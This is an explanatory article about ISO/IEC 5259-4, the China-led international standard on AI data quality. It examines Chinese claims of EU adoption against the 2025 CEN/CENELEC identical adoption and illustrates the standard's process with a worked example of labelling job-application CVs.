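# ISO/IEC 5259-4, the China-led standard on AI data quality, and its adoption in Europe

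## What did China announce, and what is a technical standard?

ISO/IEC 5259-4 is an international standard that sets out a process for ensuring the quality of the data that organisations use in analytics and machine learning. In machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, a program derives its rules from examples, so faults in the examples tend to become faults in the program. ISO and IEC, two standards organisations in Geneva, published the standard in July 2024. On 24 November 2026 a Chinese standards expert told a government press conference that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted it, and that China had led the drafting. Some Chinese headlines shortened this to the claim that the EU had adopted the standard. The EU's law on AI, the AI Act, has its own data requirements, and a company that sells AI in Europe would want to know whether the standard is now one of them.

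CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies that are not part of the EU, adopted the text unchanged in May 2025, a year and a half before the press conference. The EU did not make the standard law, and companies remained as free to ignore it as before. The cover of the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists CEN as the approving body, and the foreword contains no reference to an EU law or to a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the field for directives or regulations reads "None".

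### The statements of 24 and 26 November 2026

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees China's standards, held the press conference. Fan Kefeng spoke about the standard. He is vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state body that works on Chinese and international AI standards. The fullest version of his remarks comes from the state broadcaster CCTV, whose report the newspaper Beijing News (新京报) reprinted as *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). Fan gave the standard's full Chinese title and said that relevant EU institutions had adopted the standard and that it had become an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in the EU. He took this as a sign of China's important role in making international rules on data governance.

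A day later, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, reported Fan's remark slightly differently, saying that EU institutions had adopted the standard *as* an important technical reference for compliance assessment. CCTV had reported that some bodies adopted the standard and that it became a reference. The newspaper's wording makes the adoption itself a decision about compliance. The European edition supports only the claim that the standard was adopted, since CEN and CENELEC took the text over as a general standard and did not tie it to any legal check.

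The second statement came on 26 November from the National Data Administration, the Chinese government's agency for data policy, again through CCTV. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported it in *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The Administration described the adopters as "relevant European institutions" and said the standard had become an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries. It identified the standard by number and said it would apply to the collection, labelling and quality checking of training data. It also credited China's national technical committee for data standards with drafting the text under the Administration's guidance, but the foreword to the European edition names the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology as the author.

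The headlines went further than either statement. The business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) ran the same "adopted by the EU" headline as Beijing News, but over a shortened text. Its article, *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026), consisted of two paragraphs about translating Chinese national standards into other languages and did not mention Europe. Two days later, DoNews' *我国牵头AI训练数据国际标准获欧洲30余国采纳* (2026), which was generated by an AI model according to its own disclaimer, described the 30 countries as adopters of the standard rather than places where it serves as a reference.

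| Wording | Who adopted the standard | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Fan on CCTV, 24 November (新京报) | "relevant EU institutions" | an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in the EU |
| Headline, 24 November (每日经济新闻) | "the EU" | no mention |
| Fan in the press, 25 November (付) | "relevant EU institutions" | the same, but by the act of adoption itself |
| National Data Administration, 26 November (第一财经) | "relevant European institutions" | an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries |
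| Headline, 26 November (DoNews) | "more than 30 European countries" | no mention |

As the press reported them, neither statement names the adopting body, the date of the adoption or any legal act. The missing date is probably the most misleading omission, because readers in late November would naturally assume that something had just happened in Brussels. By early December 2026, no full SAMR transcript of the press conference had surfaced, nor had any response from the Commission, CEN or CENELEC. Fan's words are therefore known only from press reports, and he may have said more than they printed. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, and its Chinese counterpart, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), both cover the same press conference without mentioning a European adoption.

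The Chinese word Fan used, *jigou*, covers institutions, agencies and organisations of almost any kind, so the problem with his wording is "EU" rather than "institutions". The speakers may have been using "EU" loosely, since the same CCTV report mentions regular channels between China and the AI standardisation committees of the EU, Russia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The only obvious candidate for the EU's committee is JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes and adopts European AI standards. Like CEN and CENELEC themselves, it is not an EU body. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, took part in exchanges with CESI, Fan's institute, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where the two sides discussed each other's AI rules. CESI therefore deals with JTC 21 directly, and Fan presumably knows who adopted the standard. If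 so, his sentence described a real event imprecisely, but the headline "adopted by the EU" is harder to defend.

The Administration's statement two days later is more accurate in using the word "European", and "more than 30" fits the 34 countries whose standards bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC. It is less accurate about how those countries use the standard. Seven of them, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU and do not have the AI Act, so it is unclear what compliance assessment the standard could be a reference for there. The Administration seems to have mistaken the list of countries that must publish the standard for a list of countries that use it to check AI systems.

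The phrase "technical reference" has some support, though "important" is the Chinese speakers' own word. *AI ACT AND STANDARDIZATION* (2025), from Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, Portail Qualité, lists the whole ISO/IEC 5259 series under data governance, among international standards related to the AI Act. A company in Luxembourg looking for help with its data would find the series there. That makes it a reference in the everyday sense, as one of several entries on an information sheet.

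### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on how to make, measure or do something. For example, an ISO standard sets the dimensions of A4 paper, and printers and envelopes fit it because their makers chose to follow the same standard. Other standards, including ISO/IEC 5259-4, describe a way of working instead of an object. According to its scope statement, ISO/IEC 5259-4 offers general approaches for organisations of any type or size and does not prescribe particular tools or services.

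Standards are voluntary because the organisations that write them cannot pass laws. Their committees consist of experts from companies, universities, public bodies and sometimes consumer groups or trade unions. The finished text is a copyrighted product, and EVS sells this one for €24.80 as a PDF. Firms follow standards because a customer demands it in a contract or because it is cheaper than inventing a procedure. A standard gains legal weight only from something outside it, such as a statute or a contract. The European edition requires national standards bodies to give the text the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but this requirement does not apply to companies.

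ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most fields of industry, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national standards organisations. Because computing falls between their fields, they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes the international standards on AI. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). ISO/IEC 5259-4 is one of the 44. "China-led" refers to the drafting inside this committee. SESEC (2026), the European standards office in China, also describes the standard this way, listing it among those whose publication Chinese experts led.

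CEN and CENELEC do for Europe roughly what ISO and IEC do for the world, with the same division between general and electrical matters. They are associations of standards bodies, but they are easily confused with EU institutions because their management centre is in Brussels, most of their members come from EU countries, and the Commission asks them for standards. The EU's treaties set up its institutions, such as the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which make and enforce its laws. The United Kingdom's standards body is still a member of CEN, although the country left the EU in 2020.

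CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, does two kinds of work, and the Chinese claim does not clearly distinguish between them. The committee can adopt a text that SC 42 has already written. Adopting it without changes is called identical adoption, which is how the committee adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4. It also writes its own standards, some at the Commission's request (M/593, amended by M/613) to help put the AI Act into practice. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) records that the two associations' technical boards agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to speed up the overdue standards requested by the Commission. One of the committee's own drafts, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets in AI and was still in development in July 2026.

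A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), a report by a European Commission expert forum, describes the process. The Commission drafts a request, the European committees write the standard, and the standard is then evaluated against the law's requirements. If it meets them, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity, only after it has been cited. An ISO/IEC text can go through this process too, but citation comes after European adoption, and a text may be adopted without ever being cited.

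### Data, labels and high-risk systems

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It is strictest with high-risk AI systems, which are used where a mistake can seriously harm someone's safety or rights, such as in hiring or deciding who gets a loan. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the standards the Commission has requested from JTC 21 support the requirements for these systems. Article 10 of the Act contains the data requirements and distinguishes three data sets.

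Suppose a firm is building a system to sort job applications and has the records of 10,000 past applicants. It might use 8,000 of them as training data, the examples from which the model learns which features of an application go with success. Another 1,000 could serve as validation data, which the developers use to compare versions of the model, adjust the settings and choose the best version. Because they chose that version partly for its score on those records, the score tends to overstate how well it will do on new applicants. They therefore keep the last 1,000 as test data, used only at the end to estimate the finished system's performance on new applicants. If some test records slip into the training set, the estimate is unreliable, because the model may have memorised them. The standard uses only two categories, training data and evaluation data.

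To learn which applicants to prefer, the model needs an answer attached to each application, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". Adding these answers is called data labelling. The labels may come from people the firm pays to read the applications, or from past decisions that recruiters made for other purposes. If the paid readers have vague instructions, two of them may judge the same application differently, and the model then learns from contradictory answers. Past decisions may be consistent but still reflect a recruiter's prejudice, for example against applicants with career gaps, and the model will reproduce it. A biased model can still score well in testing, because the test data are usually labelled in the same way and can contain the same bias. ISO/IEC 5259-4 has a separate chapter on data labelling.

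Before the firm may sell such a system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. An outside body assesses some products, but the Act lets the provider of a hiring system do the assessment itself. The provider checks its documentation and quality procedures against the law, then declares that the system complies. A provider that followed ISO/IEC 5259-4 could include its records from that process in its documentation as evidence of how it handled its data.

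That is probably the most that "technical reference for compliance assessment" can mean at present. The Chinese phrase in all the reports, *hegui pinggu*, is looser than the English might suggest. It can describe any review of whether a company is meeting its obligations, including one the company carries out for its own purposes. Chinese standards and regulations normally use another term, *hege pingding*, for formal conformity assessment.

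## How did the standard become a European one?

ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2024, and JTC 21 then took it up as a candidate European standard. A draft went out for comment at the end of January 2025, CEN approved it on 18 May, and the European edition came out on 21 May. Under the foreword that CEN and CENELEC added to the ISO/IEC text, national standards bodies had until November 2025 to publish the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. None of these steps required a decision by the Commission, the Parliament or the Council.

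### The agreements with ISO and IEC

CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 so that their committees would not write two standards on the same subject. CENELEC and IEC have had a similar arrangement since the same year, called the Frankfurt Agreement since 2016. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), members of both organisations undertake to work at the international level first, and the main aim of the Vienna Agreement is identical texts.

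ISO and CEN often put the same draft to their members at the same time, so that it becomes an international and a European standard together. This parallel voting was not possible for ISO/IEC 5259-4, because SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. According to CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, JTC 1 standards fall under both agreements but are permanently exempt from parallel voting, so each European adoption needs a separate decision. Somebody in Europe therefore had to choose this text and propose it, which gives the Chinese account some support.

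Adopting the standard was an easy decision. CEN normally starts a project only if at least five members commit to working on it, but it waives this condition for ISO texts that it adopts unchanged, which also need no drafting. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a joint committee such as JTC 21 can open a project by a simple majority of those voting.

### The enquiry and the vote

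The next stage is the enquiry, a public consultation combined with a vote by the national bodies. Under the regulations, it lasts 12 weeks. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2025), issued the draft in German and English on 31 January 2025. The Slovenian draft, from SIST (2025), consisted of a national cover page followed by the ISO/IEC standard, including its Geneva copyright notice.

Lithuania took comments from 31 January to 3 April and received none, according to the Lithuanian standards portal's entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025). Larger countries may have submitted some. ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025* (2025) gives 24 March as the closing date of Serbia's vote. These national deadlines presumably left each body time to settle its position before the European one. If the enquiry opened across Europe on 31 January, its 12 weeks ended on 25 April.

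The dates also show that the members voted only once. A European standard usually goes through a second, eight-week ballot called the formal vote. CEN approved this standard on 18 May, only 45 days after even the early Lithuanian deadline, so there was no time for a formal vote. The regulations allow a committee to skip it if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes.

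Each CEN member has one vote, and abstentions do not count. A standard passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least 55% of the votes cast are in favour.
- The countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries that voted.

If all 34 members vote, approval requires votes in favour from 19 of them, together representing about 408 million people. CENELEC instead gives votes fixed weights, from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries, and sets the threshold at 71%. CEN approved this standard, so CEN's method should have applied. The figures below come from the January 2026 edition of the regulations, which lists no change to this method since the 2025 edition.

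| Members | Number | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries | 27 | 71.6% |
| Norway and Iceland | 2 | 1.0% |
| Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia | 4 | 16.4% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 11.0% |

These members are the "more than 30 European countries" in the National Data Administration's statement. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single market to them. The regulations put them in the same membership class as the EU countries. The other five non-EU members are also outside the Area, and the United Kingdom is in a membership class of its own.

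The standards bodies of the EU countries hold 79% of the votes and represent 72% of the population, so they could have approved the text even if the seven other members had opposed it. The EU itself has no vote, and Commission representatives may attend committee meetings only as observers. Türkiye has the greatest weight of any member, at 13.6%, just ahead of Germany.

If a text fails the first count, CEN counts only the votes of the 29 members from the European Economic Area, using the same two thresholds. If Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom had voted against the standard and everyone else for it, it would have failed the first count, because the three have 38% of the population. It would have passed the second, because Germany would have been the only member opposed, with 18%. Türkiye and the United Kingdom would not have had to publish it, because a standard that passes only on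 the second count binds members outside the Area only if they voted for it.

The foreword to EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 lists all 34 countries as bound by it. If CEN drew up that list for this vote, the standard must have passed on the first count. But the list may be stock wording, and the foreword doesn't include a vote tally.

CEN and CENELEC follow a stricter procedure for standards that the Commission has requested. They count the votes both ways every time, and if the results differ and the members cannot agree, the members from the European Economic Area decide. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this procedure to an EU regulation of 2022. Since the European edition mentions no such request, the ordinary rule would have applied, with Türkiye and the United Kingdom voting on the same terms as the other members.

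### What identical adoption requires

CEN and CENELEC approved the text of ISO/IEC 5259-4 "without any modification", according to a notice in the European edition. In an identical adoption like this, they may translate the text and add their own cover and foreword, but they may not change its requirements. They can instead adopt a modified version if they explain each change and give the document a different reference number, but they almost never do. According to the Vienna Agreement slides, 35% of CEN's standards are identical to ISO texts and 0.17% are modified versions, or about one in 200 of those taken from ISO. The unchanged text is therefore weak evidence that European experts had no objections.

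European adoption matters most for what it requires of national standards bodies. *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, explains that national bodies can choose whether to publish an ISO standard that exists only at the international level. Once it becomes a European standard, they must publish it, so a single vote in CEN adds the text to 34 national catalogues. They must also not issue new national standards that conflict with it.

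In Germany, for example, DIN (2025) published its edition, DIN EN ISO/IEC 5259-4, in September 2025, two months before the deadline. The prefixes, read from right to left, show that ISO and IEC wrote the text, Europe adopted it as an EN, and DIN made it a German standard. The DIN entry also names a working group at each level: SC 42's on data, JTC 21's on engineering aspects, and a German one on data. Between the German draft and the final edition, the word for "framework" in the title changed from "Rahmen" to "Rahmenwerk".

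Some bodies moved faster. The Estonian edition from EVS (2025) was valid from 2 June, 12 days after the European release, and the United Kingdom followed a week later with BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025* (2025). The Czech edition came on 1 October, according to mystandards.biz's *ČSN EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 (369016)* (2025). The Serbian edition, ISS's *SRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2026* (2026), has a publication date of 30 April 2026, about five months after the November deadline.

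Companies remain free to ignore the standard, and a national edition mainly makes the text easier for them to find, buy and cite in a contract. CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years, but they leave the review of adopted ISO and IEC texts to ISO and IEC, so European adoption does not bring the text under European control.

### Other adoptions, in Europe and beyond

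ISO/IEC 5259-4 became a European standard together with Parts 1, 2 and 3 of the same series. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025) shows that Part 1, which covers terminology, has the same approval date and release date as Part 4, and the same foreword apart from the number. Part 2 covers measuring data quality, and Part 3 covers managing it. Moldova's standards body lists all four parts in a row among the new European standards for May 2025 (standard.md, 2025).

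JTC 21 has handled other AI texts from SC 42 in the same way. A technical report on bias in AI systems was available in Estonia by the end of 2023, although national bodies need not publish technical reports. The better-known EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which sets out how an organisation should manage its development or use of AI, appears in the March 2026 list on standard.md. ISO and IEC published the original in 2023, so it took more than two years to become a European standard, compared with ten months for ISO/IEC 5259-4.

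According to the Vienna Agreement slides, CEN adopted a total of 62 already published ISO texts in 2025, 80 in 2024 and 84 in 2023. That is more than one a week, not counting the several hundred standards that CEN and ISO develop together each year.

At least two countries outside Europe adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 before CEN did. Australia published an identical edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 5259.4:2024* (2024), on 13 September 2024, about two months after the original. Canada's edition, from CSA (2025), is dated 1 March 2025, when the European enquiry was still open. Neither country belongs to CEN or CENELEC, so both were free not to adopt the standard. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of demand for it than the national editions in Europe, most of which followed from a single vote.

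### The 18 months before the announcement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 5259-4 |
| 13 September 2024 | Australia publishes an identical edition |
| 31 January 2025 | Germany and Lithuania open the European draft to comment |
| 1 March 2025 | Date of the Canadian edition |
| 3 April 2025 | Lithuania closes its comment period |
| 18 May 2025 | CEN approves the standard |
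| 21 May 2025 | CEN and CENELEC release it |
| 2 June 2025 | The Estonian edition becomes valid |
| September 2025 | Germany publishes its edition |
| November 2025 | Deadline for national editions and for withdrawing conflicting standards |
| 30 April 2026 | Serbia publishes its edition |
| 24 November 2026 | Fan Kefeng tells the press conference of the adoption |

Fan made his statement eighteen months after the European release and a year after the deadline for national editions. There is no known European decision from 2026 that would explain the timing. The only dated step on this standard in 2026 was Serbia's late publication, which came seven months before the press conference and is unlikely to have prompted it. ISO/IEC 42001 was adopted in March 2026, but it is a different standard.

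The press conference itself is a more likely explanation. It was an overview of China's work on international AI standards, and 付 reported that officials also listed published standards on industrial maintenance and water management and an ISO logistics committee that China had helped to set up. A European adoption from the previous year would fit in such a list, but it became misleading when newspapers reported it on its own as that day's news. Fan may also have had a more recent event in mind, such as a European body starting to use the standard in its assessments, but the press reports of his remarks mention none.

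## What does the standard ask an organisation to do?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 5259-4 decides what it needs the data for, chooses measures and targets, checks the data against them, repairs what falls short and then approves the data for use. The standard's public pages set no pass mark. Because each organisation sets its own targets, two firms with identical data could both follow the standard, and one could approve the data while the other rejected them.

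In another version of the hiring example, a firm wants a model to sort job applications and has 1,000 CVs. Two recruiters have each read every CV and labelled it "suitable" or "unsuitable".

| | Second recruiter: suitable | Second recruiter: unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| First recruiter: suitable | 160 | 60 |
| First recruiter: unsuitable | 40 | 740 |

The recruiters agree on 900 CVs and disagree on 100. Thirty of the CVs lack a work history. The firm has to decide whether it can train a model on these CVs and, if not, what to fix first.

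### What is public, and what is binding

ISO and IEC sell the full text, and the free previews stop early. SIST's preview of the Slovenian draft contains the table of contents, Clauses 1 to 5 and the opening lines of Clause 6. A preview of the final draft, ISO/IEC (2024), dates from March 2024, four months before publication, and runs one page further. Clause 5 has the same wording in both, so the extra page probably matches the published text too. The remaining clauses fill more than 20 of the 28 numbered pages, and only their headings are free, which show the topics and their order. The CV firm's steps under those headings are ordinary machine learning practice, and the standard's wording may be stricter or looser.

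In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "can" marks a possibility. The free pages of ISO/IEC 5259-4 contain no "shall" addressed to the organisation using the standard. Clause 5 consists of recommendations, the opening of Clause 6 lists outcomes that the process "can include", and the scope describes the content as guidance. The paid clauses may well contain requirements. The scope of Part 5 of the series, ISO/IEC (2025), leaves "process requirements" to Part 4, which suggests that the committee thought Part 4 had some.

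Part 3 is more clearly a set of requirements. It contains requirements and guidance for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality, but no detailed process, methods or metrics (ISO/IEC, 2024). According to its introduction, Part 4 provides a process that organisations can use to meet the requirements in Part 3. A firm could presumably meet them with another process, and a firm that wants to claim conformity would probably start from Part 3.

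| Part | Subject | Published | Use to the CV firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms, examples and how the parts fit together | 2024 | A definition of data quality |
| 2 | Measures | November 2024 | Ways to put a number on gaps and errors |
| 3 | Management requirements | July 2024 | Rules for running and reviewing its data quality work |
| 4 | Process | July 2024 | Steps from raw CVs to an approved training set |
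| 5 | Governance | February 2025 | A framework for the board's oversight |

Part 1 connects the documents in the series, according to its scope in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025). ISO's product page for Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes that part as a flexible framework for a data quality management system. India is also adopting the series, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Draft IS/ISO/IEC 5259-5* (2025) lists the same five parts. The final draft of Part 4 mentions a sixth document, a technical report on visualising data quality, which was at an early stage in 2023.

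The parts are less closely connected than their numbering suggests. An ISO standard must list the other documents whose content forms part of its requirements. Part 4 lists Part 1 and two general standards on AI terms and machine learning systems, but not Part 2 or Part 3. A firm can therefore follow Part 4 using data quality measures it chooses itself. In the summer of 2024 firms had little alternative, because Part 2 came out four months after Part 4.

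### The principles

Clause 5 opens with the definition from Part 1, which says that data have quality if they meet "the organization's requirements for a specified context". Quality therefore depends on what the data are used for. The 1,000 CVs might be good enough for a model that only puts applications in a rough reading order, but not for one that rejects people automatically. They might also be suitable for hiring accountants but useless for hiring nurses.

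The clause recommends that organisations define and document their own principles, taking eight points into account. Half of them concern measurement:

- The data suit the task.
- The organisation describes quality through named characteristics, such as completeness.
- It measures the data and compares the results with targets.
- It checks at each stage whether the work is still on course to meet them.

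The standard also covers correctness and robustness under testing, including adversarial testing, which uses deliberately difficult inputs to find errors. The CV firm could slip a few CVs with obvious faults into the recruiters' pile and see whether the recruiters notice. It could also give them the same CV twice under different names.

The clause also recommends alignment with the organisation's own requirements for security, privacy, fairness and ethics. For example, the CV firm could check the labels against a policy that career gaps should not count against applicants. If it has no fairness policy, this recommendation gives it nothing to check against, and the public pages don't supply a default.

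The standard also covers the health and well-being of annotators, the people who attach the labels, which is less expected in a technical document. This matters most for workers who spend their days labelling violent images. For two recruiters labelling 1,000 CVs each, the main risk is tiredness, which also makes the labels worse. The last point is documentation. The others depend on it because without it nobody outside the project can tell whether the firm kept to its principles.

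The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) also treats quality as fitness for purpose, and is more open about the reason. It advises organisations to weigh quality against cost and accept that some errors will occur, and warns that exceeding the quality target costs more. This is the best argument for letting firms set their own targets. A single minimum for all uses would be wastefully strict for a model that recommends films and perhaps too lax for one that screens job applicants.

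A firm that is allowed to choose its own target can choose one that its data already meet. The recommendation to document everything limits this a little, because a reviewer can ask why the firm chose that target, but the firm can still choose a low one.

### Planning and targets

Clause 6 contains the framework, which has four activities: planning, evaluation, improvement and validation of the process. According to the final draft from ISO/IEC, the outcomes can include:

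- a data quality strategy
- a data quality plan
- data quality requirements, with measures and targets
- work products, such as measurement results, failure reports and records of the improvements made
- guidance on improving the process itself
- approval to use the data in the project

For a modest-sized firm, the first three might fit on two or three pages. Suppose the CV firm writes that at least 95% of CVs must have a work history, at least 95% of the labels in a checked sample must be correct, and the recruiters' agreement must reach 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. It also names the person who will decide whether to approve the data. The firm chooses all of these figures itself.

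A firm that sets its data quality targets after seeing the results can choose targets its data already meets. The standard's public pages contain no explicit rule against this, but Clause 5 refers to "specified targets" and to checking progress towards them at each stage, which makes little sense unless the targets already exist.

### Measuring the CVs

Part 2 provides the terms for the evaluation. The table of contents in ISO/IEC (2024) lists 23 characteristics of data quality in four groups. Accuracy, completeness and consistency are in the group that concerns the data themselves. Others, such as availability and recoverability, depend on the computer system that holds the data. Another group of nine includes balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, which matter particularly when a model learns from the data. The Japanese guidebook uses the same groups and adds one for sensor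 data.

No organisation needs all 23 characteristics. Recoverability, for instance, is a matter for the firm's IT department and has little to do with whether a CV is correctly labelled "suitable". Part 2 also allows organisations to extend or modify the set.

The firm needs two more results to complete its evaluation. Suppose a senior recruiter rechecks 100 of the 900 CVs the two recruiters agreed on and finds four labels wrong. A panel then settles the 100 disputed CVs and calls 45 suitable, which brings the totals to 205 suitable and 795 unsuitable. Part 2's formulas are in its paid pages, so the formulas below are common forms of these measures and may differ in detail from the standard's.

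| Characteristic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | CVs with a work history ÷ all CVs | 970 ÷ 1,000 = 0.97 |
| Consistency | CVs with matching labels ÷ CVs with two labels | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ labels checked | 96 ÷ 100 = 0.96 |
| Balance | CVs in the smaller class ÷ CVs in the larger class | 205 ÷ 795 = 0.26 |

Even the simplest of these depends on what the firm counts. If each CV has five fields and only the work history has gaps, 30 of 5,000 entries are missing, so completeness is 0.994 across all fields but 0.97 for the work history alone. Both figures are correct, but the firm should report the second because its model relies on the work history.

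The balance figure shows about four unsuitable CVs for every suitable one. This is not necessarily a fault, since it may accurately reflect the applicants. But a model that rejected everybody would match the labels 79.5% of the time, and the firm would need to know this to judge a model that scored 80%.

The same imbalance flatters the recruiters' agreement. The first recruiter called 220 CVs suitable and the second called 200 suitable. Had they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed often:

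- Both would say "suitable" for 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044 of the CVs.
- Both would say "unsuitable" for 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.624 of them.

Chance agreement is therefore 0.668. Cohen's kappa is the actual agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) = 0.232 ÷ 0.332 ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The recruiters' kappa of 0.70 means they achieved about 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

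Of the 260 CVs that at least one recruiter called suitable, the two recruiters disagreed about 100, or 38%. Their labels are fairly reliable for applicants whom neither would interview, but much less reliable for those the firm might hire, who are the applicants that matter most for training the model.

Kappa does not appear in the standard's headings, definitions or list of abbreviations. If ISO/IEC 5259-4 mentions it, it is most likely in the paywalled subclause on checking the quality of labelling results. The firm can use kappa because the public wording of Clause 5 recommends measuring against targets but does not prescribe a measure. It could have chosen raw agreement instead and reported 0.90.

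### Improvement, validation and approval

The CVs meet the firm's targets for completeness and accuracy, but their kappa is 0.70, below the target of 0.80. Under its own plan, the firm can't approve the data yet. It has to record the failure, find the cause and try to remove it.

The firm could start by reading the 100 disputed CVs. Suppose many come from people changing careers, whom the first recruiter tends to accept and the second tends to reject. The instructions never covered career changers, so each recruiter followed their own rule. The firm decides which rule it wants, adds it to the instructions with a few examples, and has the recruiters relabel the affected CVs.

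Agreement on those CVs will almost certainly rise, but this is weak evidence that the new instructions work, because the recruiters have already discussed them. A better test is to have the recruiters label new CVs without conferring. Suppose they label 200. Both say "suitable" for 36 and "unsuitable" for 152, only the first recruiter says "suitable" for 7, and only the second does for 5. Agreement is 0.94, chance agreement is again about 0.668, and kappa is 0.82. The firm has met its target, though with only 200 CVs the true kappa could easily be somewhat below 0.80.

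The firm also needs to decide what to do with the 30 CVs that have no work history, even though completeness met its target. Deleting them is the quickest repair and would raise completeness to 1.00. But if most of them came from school leavers, the model would have no data from which to learn about people applying for their first job. That would reduce representativeness, the match between the data and the people the model will assess. The firm could instead ask the applicants for the missing details, or record "no work history" as information, since the blank is accurate for a school leaver.

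Clause 6.5 covers validation, which checks the process, whereas evaluation checks the data. For the CV firm, validation could mean checking whether its procedure would have caught the problem with career changers if the senior recruiter had not been looking. The fresh batch partly tests this.

If all goes well, the named person approves the data, and the firm keeps the plan, the measurements, the failure report and the revised instructions. If the firm had set its kappa target at 0.60, the labels would have passed in the first round, nobody would have read the disputed CVs, and the model would have learned two conflicting rules about career changers. The lower target would not have looked odd, because customary thresholds for acceptable agreement run from about 0.6 to 0.8. With either target, the firm would have planned, measured, compared and documented, as Clause 5 recommends.

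### From data requirements to decommissioning

Clause 7 applies the framework to machine learning and divides the life of a dataset into six stages. More than half of the clause's roughly ten pages cover data preparation.

The firm sets its *data requirements* before it gathers any data. It writes down what the model will do, for which jobs and in which countries, and what a CV must contain to be useful. In *data planning*, it decides where the CVs will come from, who will label them, how long that will take and how much it can spend. The plan should also settle choices such as whether both recruiters read all 1,000 CVs, or one reads them all and the other reads only a sample of 200. If each CV takes three minutes, the first option takes 100 hours and the second takes 60, but the second gives a less certain estimate of how much the recruiters agree.

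*Data acquisition* is the collection of the data. The firm exports the CVs from its recruitment software and records the period and vacancies they cover, along with any filter the software applied. If the export leaves out people who withdrew their applications, the firm cannot detect the omission later by measuring the exported file.

*Data preparation* has seven more headings after those on types of learning. The first is dataset composition, where the firm decides which CVs to use for training and which to keep for evaluation. If someone applied twice, both CVs should go in the same set. The size of the evaluation set also matters. A random fifth of the 1,000 CVs would contain about 41 suitable ones, so each mistake on a suitable applicant would change the model's score for that group by more than two percentage points.

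Labelling and annotation come next, followed by quality assessment and quality improvement, where the firm would do the measuring and repairing described above. De-identification, the removal of details that reveal who a person is, comes after these, but the work need not follow the order of the headings. The CV firm has a good reason to remove names and photographs before the recruiters start reading, so that these details can't sway them. It also has a reason to keep some record of applicants' sex and age, because without one it can't check whether the labels treat groups differently. A common compromise is to keep such details in a separate file with restricted access. The last heading is encoding, which turns the text of a CV into a form that a program can process.

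*Data provisioning* is the handover of the finished data to the people who build the model. The firm would freeze a version of the data at this point, so that it can later say exactly which CVs and labels the model learned from. *Data decommissioning* ends the cycle, when the firm deletes or archives the data. Stray copies make this difficult in practice, because the recruiters may have CVs in their e-mail and a contractor may have kept the labelled file.

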